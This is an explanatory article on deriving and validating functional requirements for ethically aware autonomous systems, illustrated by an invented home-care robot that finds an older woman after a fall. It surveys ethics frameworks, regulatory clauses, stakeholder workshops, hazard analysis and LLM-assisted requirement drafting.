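# Deriving and validating functional requirements for ethically aware autonomous systems

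## What ethical awareness and functional requirements mean

An ethically aware autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or program that chooses its actions without a person directing each one. While it runs, it represents ethical considerations and uses them in those choices. Care robots, driverless cars and monitoring drones are typical examples. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with working out what a system has to do and stating this so that others can build and test the system. For ethically aware systems, engineers have to turn contested terms such as dignity, privacy and consent into statements exact enough for a programmer. They then have to check whether these are the right statements, often by asking people who know the setting to review them.

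### A fall at home

In an invented case, a home-care robot finds its user, an older woman, on the floor after a fall. She is awake and asks the robot not to call anyone, but her daughter has asked it to tell her about every fall. The robot can see, hear, speak and use the telephone, but it cannot examine anyone, so it does not know whether the woman is hurt.

Safety is a reason to call someone, since an injury may get worse while she lies there. Self-determination is a reason to do as she asks, because she is an adult in her own home and has said what she wants. Privacy is another, because the fall is a fact about her body, and her daughter's wish to know about it, however loving, does not by itself give her daughter a right to know. The options also differ in how reversible they are, which a list of values doesn't show. If the robot stays silent, it can still call later, but it can't take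 back a call it has made. Waiting too long, though, may also cause harm that nobody can undo.

### The vocabulary of requirements

A requirement is a statement of something a system must do or a quality it must have. "The robot shall respond to a fall" is a poor requirement because it doesn't define what counts as responding. A functional requirement describes something the system must do, such as detect, check, ask or explain. An example is "the robot shall ask a fallen user whether she wants help." A non-functional requirement describes a quality the system must have or a limit it must respect, such as "the robot shall ask this question within ten seconds of the fall." This limit applies only if the robot can ask the question.

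Elicitation means finding out what the system must do, from people, documents, scenarios and analysis of possible harm. Here it might mean talking to the mother and daughter separately, and learning that when the daughter says "every fall" she includes stumbles her mother would never mention.

Validation checks whether the requirements are right for the people and the setting. For example, a nurse might object to the requirement "the robot shall obey a refusal of help" because a woman with a head injury may refuse out of confusion. Verification checks whether a design or a built system meets the requirements as written. Testers might stage forty falls, refuse help each time, and count how often the robot records the refusal. The nurse's objection would still hold if the robot passed all forty tests, because they don't check whether the robot should obey a confused patient's refusal.

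### Which machines count as ethically aware

Almost any machine can do good or harm, so the term needs a boundary. In 2009 the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
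- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security, like the cash machine that checks the balance and limits the day's withdrawals.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent also makes ethical judgements, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the prime example.

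A care robot programmed to dial the emergency number whenever its sensors register a fall would be an implicit agent. Its designers weighed safety against other concerns in advance, and the robot does not take the woman's refusal into account. An explicit agent would weigh her refusal, the daughter's request and any signs of injury to choose a response. Moor describes such an agent as acting from ethics and not merely according to it. Ethically aware systems are explicit agents. Their definition does not require consciousness, and Moor thought full agents too high a target for the present and implicit ones too low.

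Engineers have since tried to define the concept for their own purposes. *A Reference Architecture for Ethical-aware Autonomous Systems* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition, a set of requirements and an architecture, which is a reusable plan of the parts a system needs and how they connect. The definition concerns systems that work with people, whether those people take the initiative, react to the machine or stay passive. Such systems monitor their surroundings, include ethical considerations in their decisions, and keep adjusting their behaviour to regulation and to the preferences of the people concerned. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team that includes three of the same researchers, states more briefly that ethical awareness entails applying ethical reasoning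 and principles to evaluate alternative courses of action and make informed decisions. A robot with only one possible response to a fall is not ethically aware in this sense, however kind the response, because it has no alternatives to evaluate.

The line between explicit and implicit agents is still blurry, and the robot in that later paper is close to it. In the scenario, a humanoid robot helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre keep to their diet and exercises, under nine SLEEC rules (rules drawn from social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms). A separate program consults the rules while the robot works, and engineers can add or remove them, so the ethical content is explicit and in use at runtime. But when the benefit of exercise conflicts with a patient's wish to rest, the robot follows a resolution that the researchers wrote into the rule beforehand. Moor wanted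 an explicit agent to work out such conflicts itself, so the robot perhaps only half meets his definition, although it meets the engineers' definition.

In *Ethics by Design*, Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues (2018) ask, "Can we, and should we, build ethically-aware agents?" They describe two alternatives. A human supervisor can watch the machine and step in, provided the supervisor knows enough about the situation. Or designers can regulate the surroundings so tightly that the machine cannot deviate, as on smart highways where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles. Neither works well in the case of the fall. Nobody can regulate a private home like a motorway, and to bring in a supervisor the robot must tell someone about the fall, which the woman has just asked it not to do. Calling a nurse bound by confidentiality may be less intrusive than calling the daughter, but it would still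 go against the woman's request.

Dignum and colleagues are guarded about whether machines can reason ethically. They argue that a machine selects only among categories or decisions that a programmer supplied, directly or through learning, a claim that predates today's large language models and may need restating. Society presumes that people, but not machines, are moral agents, so it must ask for proof of a machine's ethical reasoning. They found no agreement on what that proof would look like, and greater capability alone does not supply it. As for whether machines should reason ethically, they expect explicit ethical reasoning to be needed only when a system has had to go outside limits that people fixed in advance as ethical, or when ethical principles conflict, as they do in the fall. In their view, the humans who design, program, customise, deploy or use the machine must remain accountable,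 even for decisions they hand over to it.

### The feedback loop

Engineers also need to know where ethical considerations enter a running machine. Many of them use a feedback loop called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over a shared store of knowledge. In the fall case, the monitoring step might use the camera to detect a person on the floor and the microphone to pick up her words. The analysis step compares these readings with the knowledge store, which holds the daughter's request, and finds that the user is conscious, that she has refused help, and that her refusal conflicts with the request. The planning step lists the robot's options (call the daughter, call an ambulance, or stay and ask again in five minutes) and picks one. The execution step carries it out, for example by telling her that the robot will stay beside her and ask again shortly. The loop then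 repeats with fresh readings, so the robot can change course if her speech begins to slur.

Designers disagree about where in this loop the ethics should go. The reference architecture spreads ethical reasoning over all four steps. De Sanctis and colleagues leave the robot's ordinary control software unchanged and add a second loop around it, an "enforcer" that intervenes to keep the robot within its ethical rules. They tested the enforcer in simulation and on a real robot, and report that it kept to the rules and added negligible running time. This is verification in the sense used above. For validation, they asked outside experts whether the nine rules are good ones.

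*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) credits the MAPE-K loop with providing a structured trail through its steps and stored knowledge, and with being able to switch a system's operating mode to keep it within ethical limits when the context changes. The loop is less suited to giving justifications that a person can follow. For those, the paper turns to the belief-desire-intention model, which shows what the system took to be true, its goals and the plan it chose. If the woman's daughter later asks why nobody rang her, she will want that kind of answer more than a log of sensor readings.

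### Hard and soft ethics

What the planning step may choose from depends partly on the law. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, take over a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Hard ethics, as they use the term, consists of the limits that law, regulation and safety requirements impose, and no user preference may override them. Soft ethics covers the choices that remain open inside those limits, on which people may legitimately differ. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules are hard. The balance between good data, the neighbours' privacy and the disturbance of wildlife is soft, and may come out differently by season or place. (Floridi's own usage differs a little: for him hard ethics includes the moral thinking that helps to make or shape law, while engineers mostly mean the law as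 it stands.)

The fall is harder to classify than the drone. If the law where the woman lives forbids the robot's operator to share health information without her consent, her refusal overrides her daughter's request, which is only a preference. If the law requires care providers to call for help when someone's life is in danger, the robot must do so despite her refusal once the signs are bad enough. The soft region is between these cases, where the woman is bruised, lucid and annoyed, and the robot may stay with her, ask again later, or suggest that she call her daughter herself. Engineers need a lawyer as well as ethical reflection to set the boundaries of this region, which may change when the manufacturer sells the robot in another country.

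### Behaviour and ability

Suppose the engineers settle on "do not tell the daughter if the user refuses". This is a requirement on behaviour, because it fixes what the robot must or must not do in a given situation. It does not specify how the robot would know that it is in that situation. "Detect and record a refusal" is a requirement for an ability, without which the robot could comply only by luck. The same ability would also let the robot serve a family that had agreed on the opposite rule.

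De Sanctis and colleagues build this dependence into how they write rules. Every condition in a rule must be something the robot can evaluate, and every obligation must correspond to an action it can carry out. Engineers can therefore use a behavioural rule to list the abilities the robot needs. For the rule about the daughter, the robot has to recognise "don't fuss" as a refusal, connect the refusal with this fall, and determine how long it holds. It also has to identify which of its outgoing messages would reach the daughter, since a weekly activity summary could reveal the fall just as a phone call would.

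How much behaviour engineers fix in advance depends on how much they think they can know in advance. Autili and colleagues, in the 2026 paper on runtime ethics, think engineers can know rather little, because ethical preferences differ between people, shift with context and change over time. They propose that designers write "ethical meta-requirements", which prescribe how the system acquires, represents, updates and enforces preferences, and leave the system to gather the preferences themselves in use. On this approach the designers would never write the rule about the daughter; the robot would get it from the household. Testers could then no longer check the robot against one fixed list of correct responses, and a relative could coach the robot into a preference that the user does not hold. The paper leaves open how a system can update ethical requirements from feedback without enabling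 manipulation, and the research agenda it describes has not yet been built into a system.

### Are ethical requirements functional?

Researchers disagree on whether ethics is a functional or non-functional concern. In *Ontology-Based Requirements Engineering*, Guizzardi and Guizzardi (2024) analyse "ethicality requirements" as non-functional. They use an ontology, a formal account of the concepts in a field and the relations between them, to break four broad principles into more concrete ideas. Beneficence (doing good) becomes creating events that further a stakeholder's intentions, and non-maleficence (doing no harm) becomes preventing events that damage those intentions. Autonomy is defined by what a person delegates to the system, along with the associated duties, permissions and powers. Explicability becomes a record of the options, the choice and the criteria behind it. In earlier work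 from the same group, *Trustworthiness Requirements*, Amaral and colleagues (2021) also treat ethics, privacy and trust as new classes of concern and aim to understand the non-functional requirements behind them.

This makes sense, because no single component makes a robot respectful, just as no single component makes it safe. Respect depends on how the robot does everything else. But not all of Guizzardi and Guizzardi's examples for a driverless car look like qualities. "The car shall adopt a defensive driving behavior" does, but the car must also stop at a crosswalk whenever a pedestrian is waiting and explain why it chose a route. Those are things the car does, and a tester would readily call them functions.

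Other groups start from the functional side. The reference architecture's requirements are meant to identify the main functions that such a system should support. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) capture human values as normative goals, align these with the system's functional and adaptation goals, and turn the result into SLEEC requirements that software can check for conflicts. They showed that this was feasible on a network of medical body sensors. Autili and colleagues, writing on runtime ethics, take neither approach. They hold that ethical preferences differ from both ordinary functional requirements and quality requirements because they depend on the person and the context and may have no clear-cut test of satisfaction.

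Much of the disagreement seems to be about the level at which a requirement is stated. "Respect the user's self-determination" is a quality, and "detect and record a refusal" is one of the functions through which a robot might achieve it, so a team can hold both views at once. Guizzardi and Guizzardi more or less do, though they had not yet evaluated their method on real cases when they wrote.

The label still has practical effects. Engineers build a functional requirement into an identifiable part of the system, and testers pass or fail it. A non-functional requirement usually constrains many parts, and people often judge it by degree. If a team lists self-determination only as a quality, nobody is assigned to build the refusal detector, and the team may not notice it is missing until a user says no and the robot dials anyway. If a team writes only functions, its robot might detect the refusal,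 record it, and keep it from the daughter, but then ask the woman every thirty seconds whether she has changed her mind. The robot would pass every functional test without treating her respectfully. To catch this fault, the team needs to keep the original quality written down and record a link from each function to it, so that a reviewer can check whether the functions together give the user what she was owed.

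## Gathering ethical needs from law, people, scenarios and hazards

Before a team can write down a quality such as respect for self-determination, it has to find out which qualities matter in the setting, and to whom. It can consult laws and standards, ask the people concerned, invent situations in which values conflict, or search systematically for ways the system might harm someone. Some researchers now also ask language models. The team must then turn the resulting raw material, such as a clause, a complaint or a story, into candidate requirements, which are written down but not yet validated.

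### From a clause to a candidate requirement

Suppose the manufacturer of the fall robot wants to sell it in China. On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology released ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. According to Global Times, a state-run newspaper, a robot must carry a marker that plainly identifies it as a robot, and people must be able to pause, adjust or stop it. Developers who build for older people must specifically assess the risks to them and design against excessive dependence, and they may not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. For robots that learn continuously or otherwise act with great autonomy, developers must define when a human has to confirm an action.

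To turn these duties into requirements, an engineer can begin by asking who owes each one. The ban on optimising for longer use applies to the developer and requires no function in the robot, though an auditor could look for a breach in how the company trains and scores its software. The duty to let people stop the robot does require a function, and the engineer needs to specify a trigger, an action and a person: "When anyone in the room says 'stop' or presses the red button, the robot shall halt." The reported clause mentions neither a spoken command nor a button, so the engineer should mark both as guesses and record the clause beside the requirement so a lawyer can compare them later.

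The clause about confirmation is harder to turn into a requirement. The engineer could write "Before it telephones anyone about a fall, the robot shall ask a human to confirm", which seems faithful to the clause, but would still have to choose the human. The woman has already refused, and asking anyone else would reveal the fall. The clause may not even cover this robot, since it concerns machines with a high degree of autonomy. It is still useful because it prompts the engineer to ask the household who decides when the woman and the robot disagree.

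On 2 December the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed with a proposal to develop something stricter, a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. The standard does not exist yet, and the ministry will seek public comment on the proposal, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The Xinhua report by 周 and 张 (2026), *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, gives 3 to 9 December as the comment period. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) gives 18 months for writing the standard and lists manufacturers such as UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot among the drafters. Under the planned clauses, a user could turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch and would have to confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand. The robot would also have to protect privacy automatically in private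 settings.

Small differences in wording can change a robot's design. According to ABC Color, a robot must disclose that it is a robot when someone switches it on, but according to Global Times and the Chinese report, it must do so for as long as it is on. A spoken announcement at start-up would meet the first requirement, but the second calls for something permanent, such as a light or a label. This would help a woman who regains consciousness on the floor and does not immediately recognise what is leaning over her. An engineer working from summaries should therefore check the official wording before building anything, and should list clauses from a standard that has not yet been written as expected but not yet binding.

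The privacy clause also conflicts with the need to detect falls. People fall in bathrooms, which are private, and a robot whose camera shuts off at the bathroom door will miss those falls. A candidate requirement that tries to respect both concerns might be "in the bathroom the robot shall detect a person on the floor without storing or sending images". It is not yet clear whether the finished standard will allow this.

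Legal texts are a good place to start because they settle many of the hard ethical questions and give the team an authority to cite for its requirements. But regulators write for whole classes of product. The Chinese standard will apply to humanoids, so it might not cover a care robot on wheels that raises the same problems. Regulations also don't cover what this mother and daughter have agreed between themselves.

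Some standards offer a procedure as well as content. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, lists ethical hazards and gives guidance on reducing them. IEEE 7000, issued by the engineering association IEEE in 2021, starts from values instead of hazards. Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson (2026), in *The Ethical Requirements Stack*, describe its process, in which a team elicits stakeholders' values, translates them into "ethical value requirements" and traces each value through to the design. They find that the standard's phased order can be a poor fit for agile teams, which work in short repeated cycles.

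### Asking nurses, patients and relatives

BS 8611 does not specify how a team should involve the people concerned. Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, had to decide this themselves when they followed the 2016 edition for a German robot that would help nurses to reposition and hold bedridden patients. They began with a list of ethical risks from the literature, which team members and a legal expert checked and extended. Then they held three online focus groups with sixteen nurses and interviewed four intensive-care patients and four relatives. A nurse on the team reviewed the resulting concerns, and a healthcare researcher and an engineer transferred the finished list to the project's central risk analysis.

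In a second step, the researchers matched published design recommendations to the risks, again with the legal expert's help, and added them to the engineers' own requirements list. Finally, they chose how to check each requirement, with hardware or software tests for functions, legal assessment for data and liability, and social assessment for effects such as the reputation of nurses. They planned to ask users about questions such as how patients experience treatment by the robot. They left evaluating a prototype for later.

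The sources overlapped a good deal, but each added something. Safety was not on the interviewers' list of questions, but when the moderators asked the nurses to name up to three most important aspects, the nurses mentioned it most often (ten times), followed by the effort of using the robot (eight times). Six of the eight patients and relatives worried about staffing, for example that a hospital might count the robot as a nurse. The literature on unrepresentative data added a risk that no participant mentioned, which was that the robot might misjudge the position of a patient's leg because the patient's skin is black. This led to a requirement that the robot process different skin colours, accents, and male and female voices equally well. Team members added damage to the environment as a concern.

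Personal privacy was mentioned only once in the nurses' vote, but the team cannot drop it, because data-protection law applies regardless of how nurses vote. This is one reason to doubt that stakeholders' values alone are enough to base requirements on.

The procedure's strength is that it carries concerns through to the list engineers build from. It was weaker at drawing out patients' concerns. Each interview lasted between 13 and 26 minutes, had a broader purpose, and contained one open question about negative consequences, asked after a short video of the robot. Patients raised few concerns, and one observed that the robot "is never in a bad mood". Nielsen and colleagues suggest that an uncritical attitude to robots in health care might explain this, and that more interviews with more questions might have revealed more. The interviewer was a physician from the research team, and people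 in intensive care might also not feel free to criticise a project that their hospital is running.

Nielsen and colleagues also note that BS 8611 focuses on what a team should avoid, so it is less suited to finding out what people hope for. For example, the woman in the fall case might mention the camera when asked what could go wrong, but ask for ten minutes to get up by herself before anyone is told when asked what she would like.

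### Stories from stroke care

Lopez-Ramos, Pluktaite and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing AI ethics in medicine*, consulted the staff of a project developing software to support doctors' decisions about stroke patients. Twenty people from eight institutions took part, in five teams that mixed clinicians, AI researchers, software developers and others. Each team met online for two two-hour sessions in early 2023.

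In the first session participants told stories, preferably true ones, about ethical trouble with technology. One clinician described a model that detects cases of cerebral palsy in infants that doctors miss. The clinician's colleagues do not use it because nobody can explain its results, but the clinician thought that leaving those cases undetected was unethical too. Between sessions the facilitators coded the transcripts for issues and dilemmas. In the second session each team ranked the issues and wrote out its top choice in Planguage, a notation in which the writer must state what to measure and the values go in brackets. A version for the fall might be "the robot repeats its offer of help within [interval] of a refusal in [percentage] of falls". The household and the engineers would still have to agree on the values in brackets.

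All five teams brought up explainability, privacy, and the validity and robustness of the model. Fairness was mentioned twelve times, but teams often ranked it fifth or lower. Four teams produced full drafts, and the fifth produced only fragments. In that team, people from the same institution sat together, and the facilitators noticed that subordinates spoke less than their leader.

One aim was to see whether such workshops reveal needs that the EU's guidelines lack. The European Commission's expert group set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019, and Lopez-Ramos and colleagues could not map six of the issues to them: time sensitivity, validity, prevention of harm to patients, patient-inclusive care, quality of life, and the prevention of lawsuits. Some of these look like real additions. Delay harms stroke patients, and none of the seven requirements is about speed. A patient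 may also care more about quality of life after treatment than about the odds of survival. Prevention of harm and validity are less convincing additions. The guidelines already include "technical robustness and safety", and participants used "validity" for almost anything desirable, from good data to success in a clinical trial. The workshops therefore revealed needs beyond the guidelines, though probably fewer than six, and mostly specific to medicine.

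The teams made little progress in turning these into requirements. Only one of the six issues, validity, became a drafting topic, and it did so in two teams (the paper's abstract reports none). Each team had time to formalise only one issue out of ten. Participants liked the drafting less than the storytelling, and their average rating for content and outcomes, on a four-point scale, fell from 3.36 after the first session to 2.77 after the second. The facilitators later refined the drafts and gave every requirement a deadline, but one finished item reads "The system is not a black box", which a tester could not measure as written.

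The method takes only four hours for each participant and twenty for each facilitator. But no stroke patients took part. The project had no direct access to them, and Lopez-Ramos and colleagues blame bureaucratic obstacles to recruiting and paying them. They recommend that future projects plan for patients' involvement when applying for the grant.

### Setting principles against each other

People tend to name one value at a time when they talk about their worries, but in the case of the fall, several values apply at once. *EETAS* (Menon, Carta and Foerster, 2022) proposes a workshop procedure that deliberately looks for conflicts between values. Developers first describe the planned system in plain language to a group that includes future users, regulators and members of the public. Teams then receive cards with desirable properties, such as "obeys human commands" and "promotes human physical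 safety". They discard the irrelevant cards and add their own.

The third step is to invent scenarios in which two properties conflict. Teams can apply the guide words "too much", "not enough", "uniformly", "inconsistently" and "unequally" to each property, which can reveal cases they would be unlikely to find by discussing the property in general. If a team applies "uniformly" to "maintains data privacy", it might imagine a robot that hides the fall from everybody, including the paramedic who arrives an hour later and needs to know how long the woman has been on the floor.

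In the last step, teams swap scenarios and look for constraints under which they would accept more than one outcome. For example, they might accept the robot calling for help against the woman's wishes if it had explained beforehand when it would do so. Developers can then implement that constraint as a requirement: "before first use, the robot shall explain in which cases it will call for help despite a refusal." The step is run as a game in which teams score points whenever their constraints make at least two balances acceptable. This rewards compromise, so a team might give up a limit it ought to keep in order to score points.

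The pilot had fewer than twenty participants, 93% of them with a background in design and 43% in robotics. On a scale from 0 to 5, people without a robotics background rated their understanding of ethical trade-offs at 2.6 before the workshop and 3.8 after it, while those with a robotics background rated theirs at 3.4 and 4.2. Participants gave both scores after the workshop, so the "before" scores are recollections. Because time was short, the researchers left out the guide words and fixed the list at eight properties. The robot existed only as a written description. The results suggest that participants felt they had learned something, but they cannot show whether the scenarios were good or whether developers could have used them to design a better robot.

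### Searching for hazards with guide words

The guide words in EETAS come from HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), an established safety procedure in which a team goes through a system part by part and asks what would happen if each part did too much, too little, or nothing. *X-HAZOP*, by Menon, Rainer and colleagues, adapts HAZOP to ethical hazards in two stages. The first helps a team write a story or description of the robot that people without technical training can follow. Participants apply guide words to the plot, setting, characters and other elements of the text, asking, for instance, what would change if a character appeared earlier.

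In the second stage, participants use the finished text to look for hazards. They apply words such as "more", "less", "early", "late", "opposite" and "never" to the robot's functions, physical design and degree of autonomy, and compare each deviation with what the user expects. For example, when they apply "more" to the function "asks the user whether she is hurt", they might imagine the robot asking every time the woman kneels to reach a low cupboard, until she begins to doubt her balance.

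A similar hazard came up in the workshops, which the researchers call "erosion of confidence", where a user starts to question her own feelings because of the robot's prompts. It was one of three that the 2023 edition of BS 8611 does not list. Another was "cultural flattening", where prompts to keep moving lead someone from a culture that values stillness to lose touch with it. In the third, "lack of associative control", a robot offers a video call whenever it detects loneliness, and the user may come to associate company with being unhappy. The full list has sixteen entries, several of which are variants of the same hazard.

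Two small groups produced that list, one of five university researchers and one of thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 at a school in Hatfield, England. Of the pupils who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method. No group searched for hazards without guide words for comparison. Time ran short in both workshops, and participants covered only some of the guide words and functions.

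The two stages have also never been run together. Ten writers in Belfast tested the first stage on their own fiction, while the hazard workshops used short descriptions of functions and a demonstration of a real robot. Menon and colleagues argue that older and frailer users are especially exposed to ethical hazards, but neither group represented them. The combined X-HAZOP workshop they plan would be a fairer test because it would include a wider range of people.

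### Looking for missing stakeholders

All these procedures depend on who takes part. Critical Systems Heuristics, which the planning theorist Werner Ulrich developed in the 1980s, offers a way to question the choice of participants. It consists of twelve questions about a system's boundaries, such as whose interests the system serves, who controls it, whose knowledge counts, and who speaks for people who are affected by it but have no part in designing it. An analyst asks each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. Differences between the two sets of answers point to assumptions that the designers may not have noticed.

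Muhammad, Inayat and Knauss (2025), in *Towards Ethics-Driven Requirements Engineering*, propose combining the heuristics with an existing framework for ethical requirements by Guizzardi and colleagues to help engineers identify more diverse stakeholders, draw explicit boundaries around the system and include ethical considerations in the requirements. For an autonomous vehicle, this might mean asking who speaks for cyclists, who did not buy the car or agree to share the road with it. They applied the heuristics and the framework retrospectively to an automated-vehicle project and present the result as a preliminary research design. They make a case for trying the method but do not yet show that it finds stakeholders other methods miss.

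In the fall case, the questions would usefully expose an awkward conflict. If the daughter bought the robot and set it up, the manufacturer may well treat her as the customer, even though the robot spends its days with her mother. The "is" answer would then be that the robot serves the daughter's interests, but most people would give a different "ought" answer.

### Language models as ethics advocates

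Workshops take time, and the right people may not be available. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) presents MALEA, a system intended to produce a first draft of the requirements. It gives one language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, four roles. A drafter writes requirements from a short product description, a reviewer checks them for ambiguity and other defects of form, and an ethics advocate looks for problems with transparency, fairness and data. The drafter revises until the reviewer and the advocate both approve or have each responded twice. In its fourth role, the model writes out the final list.

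Yamani and colleagues tested MALEA on two applications, one that detects fake reviews in Arabic and one that translates Saudi Sign Language into text. For each, they interviewed one researcher who knew the application for about half an hour, using prompt cards from an AI ethics deck called ECCOLA. The interviews yielded 8 and 13 requirements, respectively, which served as the reference set. They report that MALEA's recall, the share of the reference set it recovered, was 81.08% across both applications, against 75.0% for a single prompt to the same model.

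The size of this gap depends on how one counts. Several generated requirements can match the same reference requirement, and the overall figures count each match. MALEA had 30 matches and missed 7 reference requirements, and 30 out of 37 is 81.08%. The single prompt had 21 matches and also missed 7, and 21 out of 28 is 75.0%. If each reference requirement counts once, the difference disappears:

| Measure | Single prompt | MALEA |
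|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews: reference requirements recovered | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Sign language: reference requirements recovered | 8 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Both applications | 14 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Relevant extra requirements that only this method produced | 5 | 16 |

MALEA's advantage, if it has one, is in the last row. Its extra requirements included an incident response plan and a way to opt out, and it often added figures that a tester could check, such as a 72-hour limit for answering appeals. The researchers judged for themselves which extras were relevant, and they analysed only one run for each application, so chance affects the results. In one run, the single prompt produced a requirement that the training videos include women who wear hijabs and niqabs, but it did not appear consistently when they repeated the prompt. They also note that newer models had already appeared, so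 the exact figures may soon be out of date.

### What recall leaves unmeasured

High recall means that a method agrees with the reference set, which may itself be incomplete. A half-hour interview with one developer is unlikely to uncover every ethical need for a sign-language app, and deaf users might have listed quite different ones. Yamani and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The interviews and prompts make it worse by covering the same three themes, which did not include human autonomy. If someone tested MALEA this way on the fall robot, both lists could omit the woman's right to refuse help without lowering recall.

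Recall also gives every requirement the same weight. Both methods missed the requirement that people who appear in the sign-language data sign a consent form, and both missed one about documenting trade-offs between resources and video length. These misses count equally, although missing the consent requirement is surely more serious. Recall does not measure whether the recovered requirements conflict with one another or whether they were right. Precision, the share of generated requirements that match the set, penalises useful discoveries. For the sign-language app, MALEA's precision was 42.9%, partly because twelve relevant requirements outside the set counted as errors.

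Agbese and colleagues' Ethical Requirements Stack sorts requirements into four layers that agile teams already use: themes, epics, features and stories. For privacy in a fitness app, the theme was compliance with data-protection law, the epic was that users can revoke their consent at any time, the feature was a clear consent screen, and the story was that users can view, change or delete their data. A developer can start work on the story, and a reviewer can trace it back up to the theme.

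Ten researchers worked through seven ECCOLA cards in two workshops of about three hours, playing managers, developers and other stakeholders. ChatGPT received the same cards, the app's description and the researchers' own user stories. Its first answers were vague, and the researchers had to rework the prompts before it produced usable requirements. ChatGPT eventually produced 620 requirements, compared with the researchers' 249. Most of ChatGPT's were concrete user stories, while the researchers concentrated on themes and epics. Agbese and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT adds breadth to the requirements, while context and judgement come from people.

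That may be right, but Agbese and colleagues counted requirements by theme and layer and did not measure how many were correct. ChatGPT also had some of the humans' work to build on, so comparing the two totals is not fair. Somebody has to read all 620 requirements, which Agbese and colleagues admit could strain a team. Both the humans and ChatGPT neglected the card on stakeholder analysis, and ChatGPT sometimes misinterpreted it. In the fall case, this card would have prompted someone to ask about the daughter.

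### Candidate needs for the fall

The table applies material from each source to the fall. The entries are candidates, and the mother and daughter, a lawyer or an expert panel might still reject some.

| Need | Source |
|---|---|
| A person can stop the robot or take control of it. | Guidelines of China's science ministry, as reported in Global Times |
| The robot protects privacy in the bathroom and can still detect a fall there. | Proposed Chinese standard for humanoids, as reported in Global Times, combined with the fall scenario |
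| The robot understands a refusal equally well in any voice or accent. | Literature in the study by Nielsen and colleagues |
| Help comes before delay makes an injury worse. | "Time sensitivity" in the stroke workshops of Lopez-Ramos and colleagues |
| The woman knows in advance when the robot will call despite her refusal. | Conflict between obedience and safety, worked through with EETAS by Menon and colleagues |
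| The robot does not ask so often that she loses confidence in her balance. | "Erosion of confidence" in the X-HAZOP workshops of Menon and colleagues |
| The woman's interests count even if her daughter bought the robot. | Critical Systems Heuristics, as proposed by Muhammad and colleagues |
| The robot responds to a fall within a stated time. | Response-time requirement from a human interview, which MALEA missed in the test by Yamani and colleagues |
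| The woman can view, correct and delete the robot's record of the fall. | Privacy story in the stack of Agbese and colleagues |

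## Turning ethical needs into a list of functions

The candidate needs for the fall robot describe what people want, and a programmer cannot build directly from them. To meet the need "Help comes before delay makes an injury worse", the robot must detect that someone has fallen, determine how long ago it happened, and recognize a worsening injury. Each of these abilities requires at least one function, and engineers need a way to identify all the functions before they start building.

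### Five questions for each need

One way to turn an ethical need into functions is to ask what the system must sense, represent, decide, do and record to meet it. One such need is that the robot understand a refusal equally well in any voice or accent. The robot has to sense speech from someone lying on the floor, perhaps with her face against the carpet. It has to represent which fall the refusal concerns, whom she doesn't want to tell, and how long the refusal holds. Before sending a message, it has to decide whether the refusal covers that message. If so, it has to hold the message back and tell her so. It also has to record the refusal and the time, so that someone can check later whether the robot respected it.

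The need was only about voices and accents, but four of the five answers cover other things, because understanding a refusal doesn't help if the robot then forgets or ignores it.

The questions follow the MAPE-K loop fairly closely. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) describes the loop, which IBM introduced in 2005, as dividing a machine into a managed subsystem and a managing subsystem. In the fall robot, the managed subsystem would drive the wheels and dial the telephone. The managing subsystem watches and adjusts the managed one, using models that it keeps up to date in the knowledge store. Sensing belongs to the monitor step, deciding belongs to the analyse and plan steps, and doing belongs to the execute step, while representing and recording belong to the knowledge store. An engineer who has answered the five questions therefore has a rough idea of where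 each function goes.

Silva Junior and colleagues use a more formal procedure. For each "normative goal", an engineer fills in a form with the goal's source, the principle behind it (such as autonomy or privacy) and a "proxy", a more concrete stand-in for the principle. For autonomy, the proxy may be consent. The engineer also states whether the system must achieve the goal at some point or maintain it throughout, then breaks the goal into tasks. For each task, the engineer records what must already be true, what triggers the task, any time limit, what will be true afterwards, and which event could obstruct it.

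In their body-sensor network, the goal "Vital Signs Consent" comes from regulation and medical ethics, and it leads to tasks such as informing the patient of the purpose and obtaining consent to full tracking. In plain words, the goal is to monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised. The formal version is:

∀s ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(s)

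That is, if the patient has given full consent, the system does not monitor with any unauthorised sensor. This is narrower than the plain wording. If the patient has given only partial consent, the condition is false and the formula allows every sensor, although this is surely when the restriction matters most. Another task in the model applies a protocol for partial consent, so the whole system may still behave properly. But a tester who relied on this formula alone would pass a network that ignored partial consent. Teams should keep the plain wording beside the formula and write their tests from the wording.

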